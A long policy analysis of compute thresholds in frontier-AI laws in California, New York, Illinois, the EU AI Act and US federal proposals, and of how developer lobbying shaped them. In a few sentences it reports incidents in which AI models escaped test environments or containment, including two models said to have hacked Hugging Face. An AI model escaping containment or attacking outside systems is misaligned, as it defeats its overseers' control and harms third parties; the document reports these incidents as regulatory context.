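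A year later OpenAI wanted the law to be stricter. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that makes AI control systems, told *Fortune* magazine that the cost of these measures could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway. The amount of protection would depend on the size threshold. If the new duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most start-ups would not have to pay for them.

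### New York: from training cost to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much closer to SB 1047. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, whom industry-funded groups later campaigned against. According to *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, the bill in committee covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost at least $100 million to train. It also covered models built on top of those and required regular outside audits.

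Both houses passed the bill in June 2025 with a size test still based on training cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would bar developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, which SB 53 never did. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as New York governors often do. The legislature made the agreed changes in 2026 through a second bill, S.8828. The amended law uses California's two tiers and replaces the training-cost threshold with a revenue threshold. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. The amendments also removed the ban on risky releases, so the law now mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices,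 follow them and report incidents.

The new size test helped companies that spend more than $100 million on computing but earn less than $500 million. The June text would have given them the full set of duties, but the amended law gives them only the lighter ones. The change hurt rich companies that train models relatively cheaply. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model just above that threshold would have escaped the cost test. Its developer now has the full set of duties if it earns enough to meet the size test.

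Hochul's version differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state every two years. The law also lets a state agency make rules, whereas the version passed in June had no built-in way to update its scope.

Industry's influence is clearest in the loss of the audits. CSIS found that they met "fierce opposition" and were missing from the signed text, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes their removal to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Other critics challenged the state's right to legislate at all. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, argued that proposals in New York and California risked unconstitutionally burdening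 interstate commerce. The firm had made the same argument against SB 1047. A higher compute threshold would not have answered the objection to audits or the constitutional one.

### Illinois keeps the audits

Schweikert reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the New York and California laws, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to help establish a "de facto" national standard. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

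The Illinois law's definitions come almost directly from the other two laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical". The Illinois law counts compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer can't get below the threshold by leaving some of the work until after the main run.

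Unlike the laws it was modeled on, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to the unredacted safety documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes fierce tech lobbying against the bill, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. Their absence probably made it easier for legislators to keep the audit requirement, since both companies will have to pay for audits.

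The table compares the laws as they now stand. Information on updates comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the California committee's analysis.

| Law | Compute threshold | Size test for the heavier duties | Maximum penalty | Update clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Yearly recommendations; only the legislature can change the definitions |
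| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Agency has rulemaking power |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The Future of Privacy Forum lists none |

### Lobbying, copying or both?

The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which CSIS identifies as the inspiration for the high thresholds in American bills. SB 1047 and the later state bills adopted it, and it remained in use after the order ended. Copying explains its spread well. Lobbyists had criticised compute thresholds in general since 2024, but none of the letters on SB 53 discussed here asked for a higher number. Even a federal discussion draft that would temporarily override the three state laws uses 10^26.

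California's legislators put the $500 million revenue threshold into SB 53 as a concession to the bill's opponents, and New York and Illinois then adopted it. The threshold benefited smaller developers but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenues are far higher. New York's switch is the clearest sign that other states copied California, because its legislature had already passed a different size test and could have kept it.

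Companies also lobbied for matching state laws. OpenAI complained about a patchwork of state rules, and lobbyists in Illinois asked for a common standard. A large developer sells its models in every state, so it saves money when one set of documents satisfies every state's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the core duties "appear to be intentionally harmonized". Latham & Watkins expects that existing compliance programmes will need only modest changes for Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a voluntary governance framework designed to match all three laws.

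Lobbying had also affected which texts legislators could copy. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that reflected what companies already did became law. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a legislator who wanted a bill to survive had good reason to start from SB 53, which opponents had already helped to soften. Some critics seem to have accepted the result. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. AEI had earlier published the attack on New York's bill, although its writers need not agree with one another.

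A shared standard can also work against the companies that asked for it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so a stricter rule in one state can affect what they do everywhere. Opponents of SB 53 got rid of audits that would have begun in 2030, but any large developer that operates in Illinois must now have them from 2028.

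## What did developers ask for in Europe, and what did they get?

In the American states, companies mostly did not try to change the 10^26 threshold. In Europe, Microsoft explicitly asked for a higher threshold, and the French and German governments also pressed for one. These requests had not succeeded by the end of 2026. Companies had more success with a code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties, and with the European Commission's guidelines on who has those duties. Neither document changed the text of the law.

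### How the European presumption works

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, chiefly to document the model and respect copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks and report incidents. Under *Art 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore only evidence of capability, whereas in California a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model by definition.

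A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The arguments have to concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can't get a very capable model out of the class by showing that the model has good safeguards. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

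The Commission can designate a model below the threshold either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large reach. The panel could not send alerts for the first ten months after these rules began to apply, because its members took office only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

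Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and allows it to raise or lower the number. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. A developer that wants a different number therefore has to persuade the Commission without provoking either the Parliament or the Council to block the act, whereas in California it would need a majority in both houses of the legislature.

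A developer that ignores its duties risks a much larger fine in Europe than in California. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it false or incomplete information, such as an understated compute figure.

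These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include evaluating models and restricting their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A draft of the procedural rules covered access to a model through its programming interface and to its weights and source code, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

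### The compromise of 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added one, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts, and by October 2023 their negotiators were discussing several tiers of duties. One tier would cover "very capable foundation models" and another "general purpose AI systems at scale", meaning those with many users.

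Google opposed nearly all of this. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper hosted by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the company asked the negotiators to drop the "at scale" tier and to regulate general-purpose systems only in high-risk uses. It called compute, training data and user numbers unsuitable measures of risk, and its case against compute was much like the one Hooker made the following year. If the law had to have a special tier, Google wanted performance tests to determine which models belonged in it. It compared them to crash tests, which judge a car by how it behaves in a collision rather than by how it was built.

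One of its arguments used the example of two models trained with the same compute. One developer checks its data and tests the model continually, and the other does neither. The models are not equally safe, so compute fails to predict risk. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a threshold meant to determine who must do the checking. The law would require the careless developer to take the same precautions as the careful one.

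The proposal for performance tests was better, though Google acknowledged that there were no settled benchmarks suitable for them yet. Google wanted to leave the benchmarks to voluntary codes written with the industry's help, which would have given companies a large say in which companies the rules covered.

Other developers opposed regulating models at all. OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued that the Act should remain a product safety law and regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. In November the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position and proposed "mandatory self-regulation",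 in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish facts about their models, with no penalties at first.

In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to keep binding duties for models, against the wishes of the three governments, and to use compute to identify the most advanced ones. But the opponents had some success. The final text dropped the separate tier for systems at scale, kept user numbers only as one factor the Commission may consider when designating a model, and added benchmarks to the definition alongside compute. The law also called for a code of practice, much as Google had suggested, but backed it with enforceable duties.

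The 10^25 threshold suited Europe's own developers at the time. The Commission said it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's models were smaller, so the French government could accept a threshold that applied to American companies. The government would have less reason to accept it once a French developer started training at that scale.

### What companies wanted from the code of practice

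Lobbying over the voluntary code of practice could not have raised the threshold to 10^26. The threshold is in Article 51 of the Act, and only a delegated act or an amendment of the law can change it. The Act lets the AI Office organise codes that explain how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55.

The code still mattered a great deal to developers above the threshold, because the Act requires them to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The code would specify which risks to cover, which tests to run, who runs them and how often to report. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, according to a consultation document that Open Future (2025) republished.

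Microsoft's requests are easy to trace because Germany's lobby register requires lobbyists to file the position papers they send to ministries. Microsoft's entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), shows that the company's German subsidiary sent two papers to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025. The shorter one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, set out the changes Microsoft wanted in the code.

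Microsoft objected first to the draft's documentation requirements. The draft asked for details of each stage of training and of how a model's architecture departed from standard practice, which Microsoft considered trade secrets. It also asked for figures on the computation models use to answer questions, though no standard method existed for measuring it. Microsoft opposed a duty to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, along with time, engineering help and computing budgets. It preferred outside research after release and rewards for people who report flaws. It wanted to report on whether its safety measures were adequate only when a model's risks had changed substantially, rather than every six months. It also complained that the draft expected developers to commit a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment.

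The objection to requiring a fixed share of working hours was reasonable, because that rule measures effort rather than safety and penalises a company that automates its tests. The case against outside testing was weaker, since a developer has an interest in how its own evaluation turns out. Microsoft's proposed alternatives mostly apply after release, when people may already be using a dangerous model.

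The code appeared on 10 July 2025. The comparison below takes the earlier texts from the drafts of November and December 2024.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others |
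| Outside testing | Evaluators to have "non-restrictive" access on request | Required for most new models, but not if a comparable model is already known to be safe or if no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Regular reports | Adequacy and adherence every six months | Yearly review of the safety framework; six-monthly updates for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Engineering time | A set percentage for risk assessment | Adequate resources, with no percentage |

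Developers got the rigid indicators removed and the list of risks shortened, but the code kept outside testing and frequent reports for the most capable models. Bitkom's *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), a statement from a German technology trade association on the day the code was published, said that the code had become simpler since the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act. This is good evidence that the text had moved in the companies' direction, because an industry body had strong reason to complain. Bitkom still warned of difficult risk assessments and a heavy administrative burden.

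In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested against the shorter list of risks. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, objecting that the third draft had made it voluntary to consider several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) cited European case law under which only the legislature may adopt a law's essential rules. Microsoft had used nearly the same principle a month earlier to argue that the drafters were adding duties the Act did not contain. Both were right that a code can't rewrite a law, but the Act defines systemic risk so broadly that the drafters could hardly avoid making choices about it, and each side called the choices it disliked illegitimate. The final text gave the lawmakers part of what they wanted by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental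 rights when they look for risks beyond the four.

### Who had access to the drafters?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, thinks developers had an unfair advantage throughout. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In April 2025, it and the German group LobbyControl reported that model providers had attended special workshops with the chairs drafting the code. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for the questions they wanted the chairs to answer.

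One defence of the workshops is that model providers will have to carry out the tests and know which are feasible, and that a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. Companies and their associations also denied that they had got a soft text, and complaints from Bitkom and Microsoft about burdensome duties are consistent with that. None of this shows that access was equal, and a company can get many concessions and still dislike the result. The workshops make it more likely that companies caused some of the changes, but they don't show which ones, because the chairs also received comments from hundreds of other people, some of whom wanted a simpler code too.

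Companies also asked for more time. The drafters finished the Code of Practice more than two months late, three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Microsoft wanted a grace period for companies that signed. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, called for a two-year pause in major parts of the Act. The Commission refused the pause but told signatories that, for the first year, it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It could not fine model providers before August 2026 anyway, so signatories had a year to adapt. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

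A later attempt to delay the rules for general-purpose models failed. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The German internet industry association eco had asked the EU to extend the delay to general-purpose models, arguing that companies often use the same model in high-risk and ordinary products, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

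Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta still had the same duties under the Act. Its largest Llama 3 model was already well over the threshold, so the company would have to show in some other way that it complied, and the Commission said companies outside the code could expect more requests for information.

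Meta's refusal was open and lawful, which makes it different from evasion. It also had little downside, since a company can reject a voluntary code, keep selling in Europe and go on lobbying. Signing has limited legal benefit. European Parliament Research notes that only formal European standards give a company a presumption that it meets the law, and the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

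### How the guidelines set the scope

While the experts worked on the code, the Commission was writing guidelines on which models and companies the rules covered. The guidelines could not change the 10^25 threshold, which is set in the Act itself. But the Act gives no number for when a model counts as "general-purpose", or for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission had to choose both numbers, and it changed both between the consultation in spring 2025 and the final version in July.

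For general-purpose models, it began with 10^22 FLOP and ended with 10^23. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the higher figure as roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The rule of thumb agrees:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or 17 trillion tokens

The same small model would have crossed the lower threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. Compute is also only an indication of whether a model is covered. The model must be able to generate text, speech, images or video, and one that can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not covered even if its training took more than 10^23 operations.

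Raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 spared small developers and companies that train modest models for their own use. It made no difference to a developer at 10^25, a hundred times the new threshold, so lobbying by the largest companies is a poor explanation for the change. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), whose members are banks, called 10^22 sufficient for the time being in its *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI*, and objected mainly to using compute as the only test. Microsoft did not ask for 10^23 in its comments on the consultation either. The Commission may have decided that its first figure covered too many models.

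The rule for modifiers interested large companies more. During the consultation the Commission proposed that anyone who used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model should take on the duties for such models. The AI Office knew of no existing modification that large, Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported. In the final version the standard is a third of the compute that went into the original, as explained in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the two rules give

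consultation: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

final version: (3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

so a company that adapts this model can now do almost four times as much before it becomes a provider. The allowance grows with the original. California's legislators had gone the other way with SB 1047, replacing a percentage of the original compute with a fixed number.

Oddly, the new rule sets a stricter limit for companies that modify a very large model if they don't know its training compute than if they do. Modifiers often can't know this figure, because developers disclose it to the authorities and not to customers. If they can't estimate it either, the old limit of a third of 10^25 applies to systemic-risk models, and a third of 10^23 to others.

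Microsoft had raised the problem of missing information in its comments. It also opposed a proposal to add the compute of the original model and the modification together. If a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and a small firm fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^23, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25. The small firm could then become responsible for a systemic-risk model by adding 2% to the compute. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. The final test is based on the relative size of the modification, so the firm in this example would not become responsible unless it used a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

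Microsoft had less success in changing which compute counts toward the threshold. It asked the Commission to exclude the compute developers use to generate synthetic training data, because they discard much of that data and can't easily work out how much compute went into the part they keep. The Commission included it anyway. Developers therefore don't have to separate the two amounts, but a developer can cross the threshold partly because of compute used to generate data it never trained on.

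### The request for 10^26

These comments come from *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a short paper that does not name its author. The German lobby register attributes it to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025. Much of the paper answers questions from the Commission's consultation. In it, the subsidiary also requested a faster delegated act to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August, which no guidelines could have granted.

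Microsoft mainly argued that the 10^25 threshold had become too blunt and covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It accepted compute as the best available measure for the time being, because it thought data and investment would be worse and developers already had to track compute for other purposes. In the longer run it preferred to test capabilities directly, and it wanted developers to have that option immediately as an alternative to the compute threshold.

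The argument about intent has a sound legal basis. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the leading developers had moved well beyond 10^25 by the summer of 2025. A threshold fixed in 2023 will cover more and more models that lag behind the leaders. But if GPT-4 was capable enough to justify testing in 2023, an equally capable model is no safer today just because better ones have appeared. Microsoft also wrote that developers could now improve performance substantially with relatively little compute. This supports its proposal to test capabilities, but it is a poor reason to raise the threshold, since it suggests that some models below even the existing one deserve attention.

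The change would have exempted Meta's largest Llama 3 model from the presumption. It would also have made the European threshold the same as the American one, although Microsoft did not give that as a reason.

The timing was unrealistic, because on 23 June only 40 days remained until 2 August, and the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act. The Commission could have met the deadline only by adopting the act almost immediately and persuading both institutions to waive the rest of their objection period. The paper makes more sense as an attempt to get a friendly government to press the Commission for an early change.

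France had started sooner. In a document dated 20 January 2025, its government asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The same article says the French economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral. By July, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Microsoft's paper came five months after the French document, so it can't have given France the idea. It may have encouraged Germany, but nothing in the register shows how the ministry responded.

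Some experts pressed for changes, as did companies and the governments that wanted to help them. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. Although there was broad agreement that 10^25 was outdated, people did not necessarily agree on what should replace it, or on what should happen to the models that a higher threshold would no longer cover.

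The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update in September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which became the Omnibus. In February 2026, an internal list of its priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, while work on the criteria for systemic risk became the lowest priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, even though observers expected tens of models to pass it soon.

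As far as anyone has reported, the threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the 24 November issue of a regular survey of news about the law, mentioned no amendment. The European Commission's account of the scientific panel's 23 November meeting lists work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but nothing on the threshold. The lack of any mention is weaker evidence than an official statement, but a delegated act that changed which companies the EU's strictest model rules covered would have attracted plenty of attention.

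Events in 2026 had also made a higher threshold harder to defend. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules fully. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the compute figures. Even if the Commission adopted a higher threshold in December, it would not take effect before March 2027 unless the Parliament and the Council agreed to waive their right to object. Until then, developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations have to comply, or convince the Commission for each model that it is not among the most advanced.

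## How have compute thresholds fared in Washington?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration issued or proposed three rules that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration had abandoned all three by mid-May 2025. Since then, most of the argument has been about whether states may keep their own thresholds. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress proposed a new federal rule with the same threshold, but it has not become law.

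### The thresholds that disappeared

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Under the order, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations. They reported their plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights (the parameters that training produces, which are most of what a thief needs to run a copy). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, reaches the main threshold in

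10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

so the government would learn who was able to cross the threshold as well as who had done so. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. Developers would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any they planned for the following six months. The department expected that no more than 15 companies would have to report. It collected comments for a month and never issued a final rule.

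Most of the opposition concerned the president's authority rather than the level of the threshold. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, dismissed the order as red tape. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the Koch political network, disputed that the Defense Production Act let the government demand such reports, and House Republicans held a hearing on White House "overreach" in March 2024. The proposed rule rested on the same Act, so it was open to the same objection. Andreessen Horowitz's objection was more about the threshold itself. Days after Biden signed the order, the firm's founders and others wrote to him that the definition of a covered model was too broad and would burden small companies, although no company had yet trained a model above 10^26 operations.

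These rules ended more because of the election than because of the letters. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, without weighing 10^26 against other possible thresholds. Supporting a candidate can also be a form of lobbying, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump in 2024 partly because of his position on AI. They got the result they wanted, but Trump would probably have revoked the order without them because his party had its own reasons to oppose it.

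Lobbying probably mattered more to the third rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office. It mainly rationed exports of advanced chips. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, most other countries faced caps, and adversaries could buy almost nothing. The framework also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, to much of the world. The requirement began at 10^26 operations but exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

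Nvidia and Oracle attacked the framework as soon as it appeared, and Microsoft asked the new administration to relax the limits for countries in the middle group. Anthropic instead asked the Commerce Department to keep the chip limits and tighten some of them. Nearly all of this lobbying was about chips. When the department issued the rule, no closed model had passed 10^26 operations, so no developer yet had weights that needed a licence.

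The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. Trump's officials had by then kept the rule for almost four months, and they retained other Biden-era limits on selling chips to China, so they were rejecting this policy in particular rather than Biden's policies in general. The chip makers' campaign is one likely cause. Foreign governments had also protested, and Trump was in Saudi Arabia promoting American technology on the day of the announcement. The threshold for model weights was dropped along with the chip policy, although hardly anyone had argued about the threshold.

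### Removing state thresholds without debating them

By then the only American compute thresholds still under discussion were in state bills. A company that wants a state to raise its threshold has to propose a number and defend it, as Microsoft did in Europe. A company that seeks preemption doesn't have to, because Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject even if it sets no federal rule of its own.

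In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. The ban would have applied to a state law whether its compute threshold was 10^26 or 10^28. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to give companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in *The New York Times*. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so quickly, and he wanted Congress to pass a transparency standard first. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the ban.

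In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about her state's protections for musicians and children. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But the vote shows that senators would not publicly defend an outright ban that came with no federal rule for AI developers.

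Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described them promoting the idea in Congress in November. They planned to add it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, but dropped that plan in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were dug in, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

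Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that such laws burden interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same constitutional argument against SB 1047. Trump also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

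None of this repealed any state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has contested every federal move of this kind since the order, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with a power granted by Congress. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that grants one. States also kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its law the following spring.

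In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a statute that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" and set a lighter national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as their control over where data centres go and how state agencies use AI. But they could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Training is part of development, so state laws with training compute thresholds would be among the most likely to be overridden.

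### The case for one national standard

Some of the argument for federal rules is convincing. A model trained in one state goes on sale in every state the same day. Federal agencies can run tests that need classified information, as OpenAI told California in 2025. A state also can't negotiate with China or coordinate with the British government's testers.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker than it was, because the three laws largely match. Preemption would now mainly protect companies from future differences, such as a state lowering the threshold or requiring yearly audits as Illinois does. Whether that would benefit anyone else depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

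OpenAI accepted much of this in its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation dated 2 June. Less than a year earlier, it had asked California to defer to European and federal arrangements. Now it praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "harmonized" and asked Congress to build on them, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The proposed federal law would include public safety frameworks, yearly independent audits, incident reports, security for model weights and protection for whistleblowers. Once that law was in place, Congress would override state laws aimed at the same risks, but states could still regulate subjects such as child safety and electricity.

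OpenAI's blueprint goes further than the state laws by calling for compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models by agreement, would do the evaluations. The blueprint uses capability, not training compute, to define which developers would need regular outside assessments. CAISI would recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

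The deadline addresses a real worry, since a slow agency could otherwise hold up a product indefinitely. But it also means that anyone could weaken the system by underfunding the agency, without changing the law. And the company would still decide when to release, which is the decision that matters most to it. Much of the rest would require little extra from OpenAI, because the state laws already required it or soon would. Even so, the blueprint is a large change from the company's position in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047.

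### From a draft act to the FRONTIER Act

The same week, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft. Its first title covers frontier models, and the rest ranges from job training to liquid cooling. The draft has the same date as OpenAI's blueprint, so the published blueprint can't have shaped it, though OpenAI may have talked to the sponsors privately beforehand.

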